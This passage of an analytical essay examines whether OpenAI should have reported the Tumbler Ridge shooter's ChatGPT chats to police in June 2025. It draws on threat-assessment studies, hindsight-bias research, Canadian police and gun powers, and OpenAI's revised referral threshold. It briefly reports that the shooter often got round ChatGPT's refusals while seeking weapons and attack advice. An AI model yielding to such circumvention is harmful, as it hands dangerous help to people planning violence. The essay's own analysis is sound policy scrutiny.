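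The general arguments can still support OpenAI's decision if reporting Van Rootselaar would have committed the company to reporting everyone like her. A company with so many users needs to treat similar cases alike, so it can't consider the harms of one report in isolation. This is probably the best defence of the decision, but its strength depends on how common such accounts were. If thousands of users wrote similar things, OpenAI was choosing a policy. But if about a dozen employees discussed this account because it stood out, OpenAI could have reported it without having to report every novelist who wrote about murder.

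OpenAI loosened its reporting criteria before the shooting, which also weakens the defence. The reviewers may have applied the old rule correctly, but OpenAI no longer thinks it was the best rule.

Privacy supports the decision less than it first seems to, because OpenAI had already read the chats. Taylor Owen of McGill University, who wrote the memo with Hayes, told Osman that privacy concerns are legitimate but that companies are monitoring conversations anyway, without regulation. Not telling the police still spared Van Rootselaar a further loss of privacy. OpenAI could only close her account, whereas the police could question her, search her home or keep a record for years. In the inequality, the fact that OpenAI had already read the chats lowers C, the harm of a needless report, but not to zero. OpenAI might have lowered C further by giving the police a short summary of its concern and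 withholding the full conversations until they obtained a court order.

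## Did the chats show a credible and imminent danger?

Whether OpenAI could have treated Van Rootselaar's account as exceptional depends on what she had written there by the time its staff read it. Since September 2026, journalists and lawyers have described many of her exchanges with ChatGPT, some of them very disturbing. But only the chats on her first account could have influenced the June 2025 debate, and most of the published material is undated and doesn't indicate whether it came from that account or the second one, which she set up after the ban.

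### What journalists and lawyers have published

For seven months the public knew little about the chats beyond the Journal's description of scenarios involving gun violence. Mother Jones wrote in April that OpenAI's automated system had flagged "extensive activity", which suggests more than an isolated remark.

The same magazine published a much fuller article on 24 September. The Tyee reprinted it in November as *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026), so the two versions count as one source. Mark Follman, the magazine's national affairs editor, told Vennavally-Rao that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken to several people who knew about the matter. He described discussions of weapons, long fantasies about mass killing, talk of becoming notorious, and uploaded images of violence and self-harm. He said ChatGPT sometimes refused to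 answer, but Van Rootselaar often got round the refusals. The Canadian Press noted in *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) that the article does not disclose its sources. OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions.

According to The Canadian Press, the article says that OpenAI shut down one of the accounts after the user asked for advice on mass murder scenarios targeting a "famous real-world mall". This must be the first account, since OpenAI did not know about the other one until after the shooting. The detail matters more to the June decision than the rest of the article because, if it is right, the reviewers saw a user name a real place as a target and ask for advice.

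It is less clear how Follman learned this. Van Rootselaar later used her second account to tell ChatGPT what had happened to the first, and it gave her an explanation of why the content had been flagged. Follman may have read the original messages about the mall, or he may have pieced the story together from this later conversation and his other sources. The original messages would be much better evidence, because ChatGPT has no special knowledge of why OpenAI closed an account and its explanation was probably a guess based on what she told it.

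In late November a further report alleged that ChatGPT had given the shooter advice on weapons and joined in graphic violent fantasies. Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, places this in "the months leading up to" the attack. That could include June 2025, eight months before the attack, but it more naturally means the autumn and winter. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), credits Mother Jones with the same claim about weapons, so the November report may not be independent of the September one.

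The 90-page complaint that Global News covered in December alleges that ChatGPT wrote violent stories for the shooter. Fiction is the most innocent kind of violent chat, although these stories may have been part of something worse. According to the coverage, the conversations took place before the killings, but it doesn't specify how long before.

The court will not release the complete chats, at least for now. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley's ruling of 3 December keeps tactical advice and some identifying information sealed at the plaintiffs' request, according to Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*. OpenAI had wanted to black out the passages that the complaints quote, according to IT之家. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose those passages and had a strong incentive to choose the most alarming ones.

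OpenAI makes this objection itself. In a court filing that became public on 7 December, it accused the plaintiffs of "selectively quot[ing]" the conversations (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026). By the company's count, ChatGPT refused her requests over 1,800 times and suggested over 500 times that she see a professional. These figures help OpenAI answer the charge that its product encouraged her, but they do less to support the June decision and could even undermine it. A user refused over 1,800 times has kept asking for things the chatbot is trained not to provide. If many of those refusals came before the ban, the reviewers were looking at someone very persistent. The coverage of the filing does not divide the totals between the two accounts.

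### Which chats existed in June 2025

The table sorts the published material by whether a reviewer could have read it. "Unknown" means the coverage gives neither a precise date nor an account.

| Material | Source | Date | Account | Could reviewers have read it in June 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios involving gun violence | The Journal | Several days in June 2025 | First | Yes |
| Requests for advice on mass killings at a real mall | Follman | Before the ban | First | Yes, if the report is right |
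| Conversation about why OpenAI closed the first account | Follman | After the ban | Second | No |
| Weapons, fantasies of mass killing, notoriety, violent images | Follman | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Advice on weapons and graphic fantasies | Joveski | "Months leading up to" the attack | Unknown | Unknown |
| Violent stories | Global News | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Complaint about ChatGPT's newer version | Bot Mutiny | Autumn 2025 or later | Presumably second | No |
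| Questions about the timing of school shootings | Vennavally-Rao | Day of the attack | Presumably second | No |

The coverage places only the material in the top two rows on the first account. The rest either came too late or can't be placed.

Much of the undated material may also be too late. According to IT之家, OpenAI says that Van Rootselaar complained about the new version after the autumn 2025 updates and announced that she would use other AI tools, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. OpenAI would have little reason to cite such a large drop unless she had been using the second account heavily until then, so she could have produced a great deal of violent text between the ban and the updates. But this inference rests on the claims of a company defending itself in court, and it does not date any particular message.

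OpenAI could date every message, and the police probably could too. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI gave the second account to law enforcement when the company discovered it, and an RCMP spokesman told The Canadian Press that every company the force had asked for information had complied. A dated list of the first account's messages would do more to settle the argument over the June decision than further quotations that draw on both accounts together.

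### Three readings of the same chats

The people who read the first account in June 2025 reportedly disagreed about it, and the three descriptions of what they concluded come from sources of very different quality:

- **Unnamed sources, through the Journal:** some employees saw signs of possible real-world violence.
- **The plaintiffs:** OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat of gun violence against real people.
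- **OpenAI:** the account showed no credible or imminent planning.

Retellings of the Journal's article differ on what the worried employees saw in the chats. The Decoder writes that they saw red flags for possible violence, while The Peak, a news site, writes that they saw "an intent to commit real-world violence". The weaker version is safer to rely on because it is a smaller claim and still explains why employees would want to call the police.

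A complaint on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who was catastrophically injured at the school, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", Bond reports. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's statement that it found no credible or imminent planning, because the phrase may be the name of a category that software assigns to a conversation before anybody reads it. People then review the conversation partly because software makes mistakes. The alleged finding by the investigations team would be much stronger evidence, since it would be the judgement of people who had read the chats.

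OpenAI's own statements also suggest that its reviewers saw more than storytelling. 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* quotes the company as saying that the account had been misused in "furtherance of violent activities". Nobody would normally describe writing a crime novel that way. The company may have been using a standard label that covers many kinds of misuse, and it could ban her for breaking its rules without believing that she would attack anyone. But if it now argued that the chats looked like harmless fiction, it would have to explain why it chose that label.

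All three readings could be true at once. Investigators might have thought that Van Rootselaar could well hurt people one day but seen no sign that she was about to. O'Brien reports in *Suspect in Tumbler Ridge school shooting described violent scenarios to ChatGPT* that OpenAI told The Verge the logs showed no "active" or imminent planning, which is compatible with a longer-term danger. The plaintiffs might have written "real people" because the mall was real, even if she named none of its visitors. The remaining conflict is over whether the danger was credible, and only the investigators' written assessment, if there was one, could resolve it.

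### How threat assessors judge violent writing

Threat assessors distinguish between making a threat and posing one. Many people who threaten violence never attempt it, and some attackers never threaten their victims. Assessors therefore treat violent words as a reason to look for evidence that a person is moving from thinking about violence towards committing it.

*The School Shooter* (O'Toole, 2000), a report for the FBI, sorts threats into three levels. A low-level threat is vague, indirect or implausible. A medium-level threat could be carried out, even if it doesn't seem entirely realistic. The person making it has thought about the method and perhaps a place or time, but has left no strong sign of preparation. A high-level threat is direct, specific and plausible, and suggests concrete steps, such as getting a weapon or watching the intended victim. O'Toole describes this level as an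 imminent and serious danger to others. OpenAI's threshold in June 2025 used almost the same words, so on this scale it would have excluded most medium-level threats.

Later work describes patterns of behaviour rather than the threat alone. Meloy, Hoffmann, Guldimann and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Warning Behaviors in Threat Assessment*, list eight. The ones most relevant to a chat log are these:

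- **Leakage** means communicating to a third party an intention to harm a target. Meloy and O'Toole (2011), in *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment*, include diaries, journals and online posts among the ways people do it.
- **Identification** covers a desire to be like earlier attackers, or to see oneself as a kind of soldier. Studying past shootings and hoping for the same fame would count.
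- **Pathway behaviour** is research, planning or preparation for an attack. A date, a chosen place and efforts to get a weapon all belong here.
- **Last resort** behaviour shows that a person feels desperate and sees violence as the only way out. Suicidal statements can be part of it.

Assessors also want to know whether the person can get weapons, whether anything in her life is getting worse, and whether anyone around her could help. A chat log may contain some of this, but it is usually a poor source, and police, teachers and parents are more likely to know.

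Messages to a chatbot do not fit these categories neatly. The user may not think of a chatbot as a third party, in which case a chat is more like a private diary than a boast to a classmate. But unlike a diary, a chatbot can answer questions. Someone who asks it how to carry out an attack may be doing research as well as expressing themselves, and an assessor would have to consider whether the request was an early step on the pathway.

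### How often attackers reveal their intentions

Assessors take leakage so seriously because of findings from research on school attackers. *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (Vossekuil, Fein, Reddy and colleagues, 2002), a study by the US Secret Service and Department of Education, examined 37 attacks by 41 attackers at American schools between 1974 and 2000. In 81 per cent of the attacks, at least one other person knew beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning it. Those who knew were nearly always friends, classmates or siblings. Only 17 per cent of the attackers had directly threatened their targets, and 37 per cent had shown an interest in violence in their own writing, such as poems, essays or journals.

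Studies that include adult attackers find leakage less often. An FBI study of 63 people who carried out shootings in the United States between 2000 and 2013 found that 56 per cent had leaked their intent (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018). A study of 170 people who committed mass public shootings between 1966 and 2019 found that 79 (46 per cent) had communicated an intention to do harm (Peterson, Erickson, Knapp and colleagues, 2021). In the second study, shooters who had been suicidal or received counselling were more likely to have done so, and the researchers suggested that leakage may often be a cry for help.

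It would be a mistake to conclude from the Safe School Initiative that someone who talks about attacking a school has an 81 per cent chance of doing it. All three studies began with people who had attacked and looked backwards. None counted the people who said similar things and hurt nobody. OpenAI's reviewers faced the opposite problem. They had the violent writing and needed to know how likely an attack was. The relation between the two is:

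**P(attack | writing) = P(writing | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(writing)**

P(writing | attack) is the share of attackers who write about violence beforehand, which is roughly what these studies report. P(attack) is the share of users who will attack someone, and P(writing) is the share of users who write about violence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has a million teenage users, of whom 10 will attack a school, and that 8 of those 10 write about violence first. Suppose also that 1 in 200 of the other users writes something similar. Reviewers would then have about 5,008 worrying accounts, and only 8 of them, or about 1 in 626, would belong to future attackers, even though 80 per cent of the attackers had written about violence beforehand.

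More specific evidence can greatly improve the odds. Suppose that half of those 8 attackers name a real place and ask for advice on attacking it, and that only 1 in 100 of the harmless writers does the same. The reviewers would be left with 4 attackers and 50 harmless users, so about 1 in 14 would be an attacker. This is why the report about the mall matters so much. Its value as evidence depends on how rarely harmless users write the same thing, and OpenAI is one of the few organisations that could find out.

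The best-known evidence from the other direction comes from schools. Cornell, Sheras, Kaplan and colleagues tested a method for handling student threats in 35 schools, which used it on 188 threats (*Guidelines for Student Threat Assessment*, 2004). Staff quickly resolved about 70 per cent as jokes, outbursts or other passing remarks, and examined the rest more thoroughly. As far as the principals knew, the students carried out none of the threats. This suggests that most threats lead nowhere, but the schools had intervened, so it does not show what would have happened otherwise. With only 188 cases, the study could also easily have missed an outcome as rare as a mass shooting.

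### The June chats against these criteria

The named target is the strongest evidence of danger in the first account. If Follman's report is right, Van Rootselaar had named a real place and asked for advice about killing people there, and she had returned to the subject of gun violence over several days. That is much more serious than a teenager saying she hates everyone at school. It probably amounts to a medium-level threat on O'Toole's scale, if it was a threat at all, since she may have presented the whole thing as a story or a game. The mall shooting she allegedly acted out on Roblox could reflect a fixation on the idea or an interest in making violent games, but the reviewers presumably didn't know about it.

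The evidence of imminence is much weaker. The published descriptions of the first account don't mention a date, a weapon she possessed or a trip to the mall. A famous mall is also unlikely to be near Tumbler Ridge, so the plan may have looked less practical to the reviewers if they knew roughly where she lived. Unpublished messages could contain some of this evidence, but OpenAI's claim that it found no imminent planning is consistent with everything made public so far about the first account.

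Several other warning signs might apply, depending on when they appeared. Talk of notoriety would suggest identification with earlier attackers. Images of self-harm might suggest despair, which threat assessors take seriously because many attackers expect to die. If these were on the first account by June, the reviewers had a cluster of warning signs, and the case for credible danger is strong. If they all came later, the reviewers had violent scenarios and a named place, which are worrying but easier to misread.

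The chats probably fell short of OpenAI's threshold as the company worded it, mainly because nothing known about them points to an attack in the near future. Whether they were credible is a much closer question, but the report about the mall suggests, on balance, that they were. A threat assessor would probably have looked further. Vossekuil and colleagues found that some school attackers first had the idea only a day or two before the attack, while others had it for as long as a year. A user who shows no sign of acting this week may still need someone to look into her situation, and the reviewers could not tell from the chats alone whether anyone was already doing so.

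### Judging the chats after the massacre

Anyone who reads these chats now knows what happened later, and people who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In the classic experiment, reported in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how the war had ended, but the ending he gave was not always the true one. Those who were given an ending thought it had been more likely than those who weren't, and saw the facts that pointed towards it as more relevant. Guilbault, Bryant, Brockway and colleagues (2004) later combined 95 studies of the bias and found a moderate average effect of 0.39 standard deviations.

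The bias also affects judgements of blame. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those deciding in advance thought the risk justified the cost. When others learned that the city had declined and a flood had followed, 57 per cent judged it negligent. LaBine and LaBine (1996) tested a case closer to OpenAI's, that of a therapist treating a potentially dangerous patient. People who learned that the patient had become violent were more likely to find the therapist negligent, although the therapist did the same things in every version.

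Among the later criticisms, this most weakens claims that the June chats made the attack obvious, especially when a critic has read passages from both accounts together. A remark about fame or a violent story looks like a warning once the reader knows about the school attack. The plaintiffs' choice of quotations adds to this effect, because a lawyer searching a long chat history after a massacre will find the lines that seem to predict it.

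The employees who wanted to call the police in June 2025 did not have this problem, because they judged the chats eight months before the attack. Their disagreement with their leaders is therefore better evidence than a similar opinion from a politician in 2026. But their memories of the debate may be distorted. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. When people believed something had happened, they tended to remember giving it higher odds than they really had. An employee who was uneasy in June could sincerely remember having been sure. Messages written during the debate would be free of this distortion, which is another reason they would be so valuable.

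In June 2025, the reviewers could not have known that no attack would come for eight months, or that she would attack a school instead of the mall. Defenders of OpenAI also rely on hindsight if they cite these facts to show that the reviewers were right about imminence and right to doubt the mall. If she had attacked the mall a week later, the same chats would have looked like an obvious plan.

A fairer test would be to give experienced threat assessors the first account's messages up to the ban, mixed with violent chats from users who are not known to have hurt anyone, and ask which chats they would have passed to the police. The test would only work if the assessors didn't recognise the case, which might now be difficult in Canada. Neither OpenAI nor the plaintiffs appear to have published anything like this.

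## Would a police report have prevented the shooting?

A referral in June 2025 would have saved lives only if it had led the police to do something that stopped the attack eight months later. The RCMP already knew Van Rootselaar, so the effect of a report would have depended largely on what it added to the force's files and what officers could have done with that information.

### What the police already knew

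After the attack, Dwayne McDonald, the RCMP's commander in British Columbia, said officers had gone to the house several times over the years because of concerns about Van Rootselaar's mental health. They had apprehended her more than once under the Mental Health Act, the provincial law on involuntary psychiatric care, and had sometimes taken her to hospital, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

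Her most serious known episode seems to date from 2023. She set fire to her room and then spent time in an institution, according to an FBI complaint described in The Canadian Press' *FBI reveals what was in the killer's mind in Tumbler Ridge* (2026). She also wrote online that she had lost touch with reality after taking hallucinogenic mushrooms in October 2023, and she received weeks of treatment in Prince George that year. These are probably parts of a single crisis. The last reported police visit, in spring 2025, concerned her mental health, including self-harm, and took place at most a few months before OpenAI reviewed her account.

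The police also knew about guns in the house. McDonald said officers had seized some "a couple of years ago" and returned them after the lawful owner petitioned a court. He did not name the owner, but he said Van Rootselaar's mother had a valid firearms licence. Van Rootselaar's own licence, which let a minor borrow guns for approved purposes, had expired in 2024.

The date the guns were returned matters a great deal, but the police have not given it. A relative told The Globe and Mail that the guns came back roughly a month before the shooting, which would be January 2026. A photo of rifles in a gun cabinet, which the mother posted in August 2024, doesn't settle the question. Kirkey (2026), in *Why were seized firearms returned to home of Tumbler Ridge mass shooter*, treats the photo's authenticity as unconfirmed, and the photo could show guns that the police seized later or never seized.

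Local officers knew Van Rootselaar's name, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge documents reveal school shooter was ‘obsessed’ with guns*. An RCMP constable swore in a warrant application that Van Rootselaar had mental health problems and "was fascinated by firearms". He wrote this after the attack, so some of it may have come from witnesses rather than from what the detachment knew in June 2025.

### From the ban to the attack

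Much of what now looks like planning came after OpenAI's decision. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged James Cody Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington, with conspiracy to murder persons in a foreign country. The FBI alleges that he gave Van Rootselaar money and helped her plan the attack (Holliday, 2026, *‘I shot them’*). It also alleges that he at one point tried to talk her out of it. A judge denied him bail on 13 October (Steacy, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy suspect denied bail by U.S. judge*). No court has yet tested the allegations.

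The two met online about three years before the charge and lost touch while she was in the institution. They spoke daily in the six months before the killings, from about August 2025. According to the complaint, they discussed preparation and coordination from November 2025 until the day of the attack. OpenAI's defenders can fairly say that its staff could not have reported a plan that did not yet exist in June 2025.

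But Van Rootselaar had the idea of a mass shooting before she planned one in detail. Holliday quotes messages from August 2025, two months after the ban, in which she told Bryant that she wanted to commit a mass shooting and would prefer a mall to a school. This fits Follman's report that she had asked ChatGPT about attacking a mall, and suggests that she kept the same intention, or at least the same fantasy, through the summer. On 6 January 2026 she asked Bryant whether he would report her if she planned to attack her old school instead.

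| Event | Date | Before or after the June 2025 decision? | Did the police know at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire in her room and weeks of treatment | 2023 | Before | Probably |
| Police seize guns from the home | About 2024 | Before | Yes |
| Last reported mental-health visit | Spring 2025 | Before | Yes |
| Messages to Bryant about a mass shooting | August 2025 | After | No sign of it |
| Alleged planning with Bryant | November 2025 to February 2026 | After | No sign of it |
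| Question to Bryant about attacking the school | 6 January 2026 | After | No sign of it |
| Owner gets the seized guns back | About January 2026, according to a relative | Probably after | Yes |

### What police can do when nobody alleges a crime

OpenAI could have reported the conversations without accusing Van Rootselaar of a crime. The mildest police response to such a report is a welfare check, in which officers visit someone to see whether they are safe. Officers can ask questions and talk to the family, but nobody has to answer them, and the visit alone doesn't entitle them to search the house.

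Section 28 of British Columbia's Mental Health Act also lets officers take a person to a doctor against their will if the person apparently has a mental disorder and is acting in a way likely to endanger themselves or others. Officers may rely on information from other people as well as on what they see, so they could have considered OpenAI's report. The report might not have been enough if Van Rootselaar had seemed calm when officers visited. One doctor's certificate then lets a hospital hold a patient for up to 48 hours. A second certificate extends the limit to a month, and doctors can renew the hold.

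The gun laws probably offered more. Under section 117.04 of the Criminal Code, police can seize guns, sometimes without a warrant, if they have reasonable grounds to think that a person's possession of them is a danger to anyone. A judge then reviews the evidence and can ban the person from having guns for up to five years. Global News also describes two kinds of emergency order that Parliament added in 2023:

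- An emergency prohibition order removes a person's guns and licence for up to 30 days. Anyone can apply for it, including a relative, but the applicant has to give a judge evidence of danger.
- An emergency limitation on access order makes someone who lives with a prohibited person store their guns elsewhere, also for up to 30 days at first.

The second order suits a teenager who lives in a house with somebody else's guns. Courts can replace either with a longer one.

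Lawyers and firearms instructors told Global News that police may also seize guns if the owner stores them improperly or if an unlicensed member of the household can get into the safe. This could have been the easiest route, because police would not have had to decide what the ChatGPT messages meant. Q107 reported that police found unsecured guns at the house after the attack. *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Bryant told officers Van Rootselaar had stolen guns and ammunition from the family safe and hidden them in her room. Officers could have acted if they had found either situation in June 2025, but no public source establishes how the family stored its guns that month.

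### How a report could have helped

The police had context that OpenAI lacked, but officers would also have learned something new from the chats. The police visits that officials have described were about Van Rootselaar's mental health, and nothing published suggests that officers knew she was writing about killing strangers.

A report might also have led officers to look her up online. Within days of the attack, reporters for The New York Times had traced much of her online life. *Canada school shooter had history of mental breakdowns and online violent extremism*, by Stevis-Gridneff, Toler and colleagues, describes a gradual descent into mental health crises and extreme violence. Police could not have found all of this in June 2025, since she joined a forum for videos of real deaths only about five months before the attack. But by then she already had a YouTube channel that featured guns.

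A report in June 2025 would have given the police eight months to act before the attack. Van Rootselaar was still 17 then and, if the FBI is right, not yet in daily contact with Bryant. The police would have been dealing with a troubled teenager's fantasies rather than an advanced plan.

Van Rootselaar's mother might have done more than any court to prevent the shooting. She held a firearms licence and could presumably have moved the guns out of the house or changed the lock on the safe. She knew about her child's illness and evidently still kept guns in the house, but she may not have known that her child was asking ChatGPT about mass killing.

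### The return of the guns

A referral could have most directly affected whether the seized guns were returned. If the relative's date is right, the owner got them back about seven months after OpenAI's decision, so police could have had the referral on file when the court considered the petition.

Jerry Steele, a Vancouver defence lawyer, told Global News that in his experience it was "very, very rare" for guns to be returned to their owners in cases involving young people. Dan Jones, a retired Edmonton police officer, said an owner might succeed by proving that the person with mental health problems was now on the right medication and had gone a couple of years without an incident. A report to police in June 2025 would have counted against such a claim.

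The police visit in spring 2025 would also have been evidence against returning the guns, but the owner got them back. Perhaps nobody told the judge about that visit, or the judge thought that safe storage would be enough. The person with the illness may also have been expected to live elsewhere, which Jones gave as another ground for returning guns. CJDC-TV reports that Elenore Sturko, a provincial legislator and former RCMP officer, asked after the shooting what arguments the owner had made. Without an answer, it is hard to say whether one more piece of evidence would have changed the result.

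It also matters whether Van Rootselaar used any of the returned guns. On 13 February McDonald said that the RCMP had never seized the shotgun from the house or the main gun from the school, and that the main gun's origin was unknown. But in messages quoted in the FBI complaint, Van Rootselaar allegedly said she intended to use a rifle that police had confiscated and returned, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI documents on Tumbler Ridge murders reveal gaps in Canadian gun control* (2026). The next month, a court filing alleged more directly that the RCMP had returned a gun later used in the shooting, according to Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

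These accounts may be compatible. Police recovered two guns at the school, and McDonald was talking about the main one, so the returned gun could be the other. Or investigators may have failed at first to match a modified rifle to their own records.

Officials had refused to discuss the guns in the months before the November filing. RCMP Commissioner Mike Duheme wrote in a letter that the information was still part of an active investigation (Bronskill, 2026, *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*). In October, federal Public Safety Minister Gary Anandasangaree told reporters that releasing it would be "irresponsible" and denied that the decision was political. It is unclear whether the RCMP accepts the claim in the filing.

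If the claim is true, a referral that persuaded a judge to refuse the petition would have taken away one of the guns used in the attack, but the refusal might have made little difference if the main gun came from somewhere else.

### Why a report might have changed nothing

The police had known for years about events that were, in some ways, more alarming than violent writing. Van Rootselaar had started a fire at home and had needed repeated psychiatric assessment. Officers had thought the danger serious enough to take the guns, but all of this led only to temporary measures. A report of a few days of ChatGPT messages, which she could have explained away as fiction, might have led to another short visit and a file entry.

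Any measure would also have had to last until the shooting in February 2026. A month in hospital or a 30-day order starting in June would have ended before the autumn. Only a longer gun ban or continuing treatment would have lasted that long, and both would have required a judge or doctors to agree that she was still dangerous.

After a police visit, Van Rootselaar might simply have become more careful. When OpenAI banned her, she opened a second ChatGPT account, and she and Bryant allegedly planned the attack on Discord, a messaging platform. *Tumbler Ridge conspiracy complaint puts focus on messaging and social media firms* (Shen, 2026) describes months of such conversations. Discord reported them to the authorities only after the shooting, and Bryant never did, according to the FBI. Officers who visited in June would have seen none of these messages unless they kept investigating her,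 which they were unlikely to do for months without evidence of a crime.

Van Rootselaar may have had access to guns beyond the family's legal ones. A retired RCMP weapons officer identified one gun in photos she sent to Bryant in 2025 as a model that Canada banned in 2024. If it was real and she had it by June, a search could have led to an arrest. If she got it later, seizing her mother's guns would not have been enough to disarm her.

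A report might not even have reached Tumbler Ridge promptly. OpenAI had to ask the province for a police contact after the massacre. Three days later, the FBI told the RCMP about Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT accounts, according to court documents covered in CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026). Eight people had died by then, and an earlier report about a teenager's violent messages would have been much less urgent.

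### How often police action prevents an attack

There is little direct evidence on how often a welfare check or a psychiatric apprehension prevents a mass shooting. The attacks are so rare that researchers would need to study a huge number of these interventions to measure an effect.

The closest evidence comes from American research on court orders that remove guns. *Extreme Risk Protection Orders Intended to Prevent Mass Shootings* (Wintemute, Pear, Schleimer and colleagues, 2019) describes 21 cases in which Californian courts issued such orders over fears of a mass shooting. None of the feared shootings had happened by the time the paper was written. This is encouraging, but the evidence has the same weaknesses as the study of 188 student threats, because the authorities had intervened and there were few cases.

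The evidence on suicide is better because suicide is far more common. Swanson, Norko, Lin and colleagues (2017) studied 762 gun removals in Connecticut and estimated that every 10 to 20 removals prevented one suicide. So taking guns from people in crisis can save lives even though they could find other guns or methods. This is somewhat relevant to a suicidal attacker like Van Rootselaar, but the rate can't be applied to massacres, which usually involve more planning.

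Individual cases show how a warning can fail. In May 2023 the FBI passed online threats of a school shooting to a sheriff's office in Georgia. Deputies interviewed a 13-year-old boy, who denied making the threats, and his father, who said the boy could not use the family's hunting guns unsupervised. The deputies lacked grounds for an arrest. Sixteen months later a gunman killed four people at Apalachee High School, and prosecutors charged the same boy. In January 2018 a caller warned the FBI that Nikolas Cruz might attack a school, but the FBI did not pass the tip to its Miami office. Cruz killed 17 people in Parkland, Florida, the next month.

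The Georgia case closely resembles what might have happened in Tumbler Ridge, since it also involved a teenager, online threats and guns at home. But a handful of notorious cases can't show how often warnings fail, because these failures become famous when people die. When a police visit leads a parent to lock up the guns and nothing happens, few people hear about it.

### "Could have" and "would have"

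British Columbia's claim that one call *could* have prevented the shooting is hard to dispute. Officers might have found unsecured guns in June 2025, or used the report months later to oppose the owner's petition. To say that a call *would* have prevented the shooting is a much stronger claim, because it means that one of these things would probably have happened and would probably have worked. (Courts have their own tests of causation, which are a separate matter.)

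The chance that a report prevents an attack, which is q in the earlier inequality, can be broken into four steps:

**q = a × b × c × d**

- a is the chance that the report reaches local officers and they connect it with what they know.
- b is the chance that they then do more than talk to her.
- c is the chance that their action keeps the necessary guns from her or reduces her wish to attack.
- d is the chance that the effect lasts until February 2026 and she finds no other way.

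The numbers below are guesses meant to show how quickly uncertainty about each step compounds. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

| View of the police response | a | b | c | d | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | about 4% |
| Middle | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | about 18% |
| Optimistic | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | about 43% |

Even the optimistic row is below 50 per cent. This method can underestimate the chance of success because it is easy to leave out a route, such as the mother moving the guns after a conversation that the officers themselves thought was routine. Still, concluding that a report would probably have prevented the shooting requires considerable confidence in every step. A chance of about 1 in 5 seems reasonable, with a wide margin on either side. The RCMP's investigation remains open and the coroner plans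 an inquest, according to CJDC-TV. Either could narrow the range by establishing when the guns were returned and whether Van Rootselaar used them.

A 1 in 5 chance of preventing the shooting would still have been well worth having. It is twice the value of q in the starting case of the inequality, so it lowers the break-even chance of an attack from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000. OpenAI could not have counted on such good odds in June 2025, because it did not have the police's files. The police have no such file on most users who write about violence, so reporting one of them is probably less likely to help.

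## What a lower reporting threshold catches and costs

OpenAI now refers some cases to the police that it would have handled with only a ban in June 2025. A lower threshold should catch more people who would go on to attack someone, but it will also bring the police to more people who never would. Nobody outside the company can measure either effect yet. Hypothetical numbers can still show what the tradeoff depends on, and older reporting systems, such as those for child abuse and money laundering, give some idea of the drawbacks.

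### How OpenAI changed its rule

In its April 2026 post on community safety, OpenAI still promised to notify the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, which is close to its wording for the June 2025 threshold. But reviewers no longer need a user to spell out a target, a means and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and staff investigate the most serious ones at greater length, rating the overall risk against "structured criteria" that OpenAI has not published.

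Suppose a teenager asks for advice on killing people at a mall but mentions no date and no gun. OpenAI would not refer that user to the police under a test that required a target, a weapon and a date, but it could under the new one. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer Van Rootselaar's first account today, though nothing published about that account points to an attack in the near future. Unless the unpublished messages were more specific, reviewers must now interpret "imminent" more broadly and be willing to infer it from a worrying pattern.

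O'Leary's letter, dated 16 days after the shooting, describes both changes OpenAI had already made and changes it promised to make. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* separates the two much as the table below does. O'Leary used "several months ago" to date only the experts' work on the criteria, and she gave no date for the more flexible criteria themselves. But she also wrote that OpenAI had changed its referral protocol over the past several months, so the looser rule very probably came before the shooting. OpenAI could still have finished parts of it in the two weeks afterwards.

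| Change | Date, by OpenAI's account | Before the shooting? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside experts help to refine the criteria | "Several months" before 26 February 2026 | Yes |
| Criteria no longer require a target, means and timing | By 26 February 2026 | Very probably |
| Experts help to assess difficult cases | By 26 February 2026 | Probably |
| Direct contact with Canadian police | Promised on 26 February 2026 | No |
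| Better detection of banned users who return | Promised on 26 February 2026 | No |
| Periodic checks on how readily the automated system flags violence | Promised on 26 February 2026 | No |

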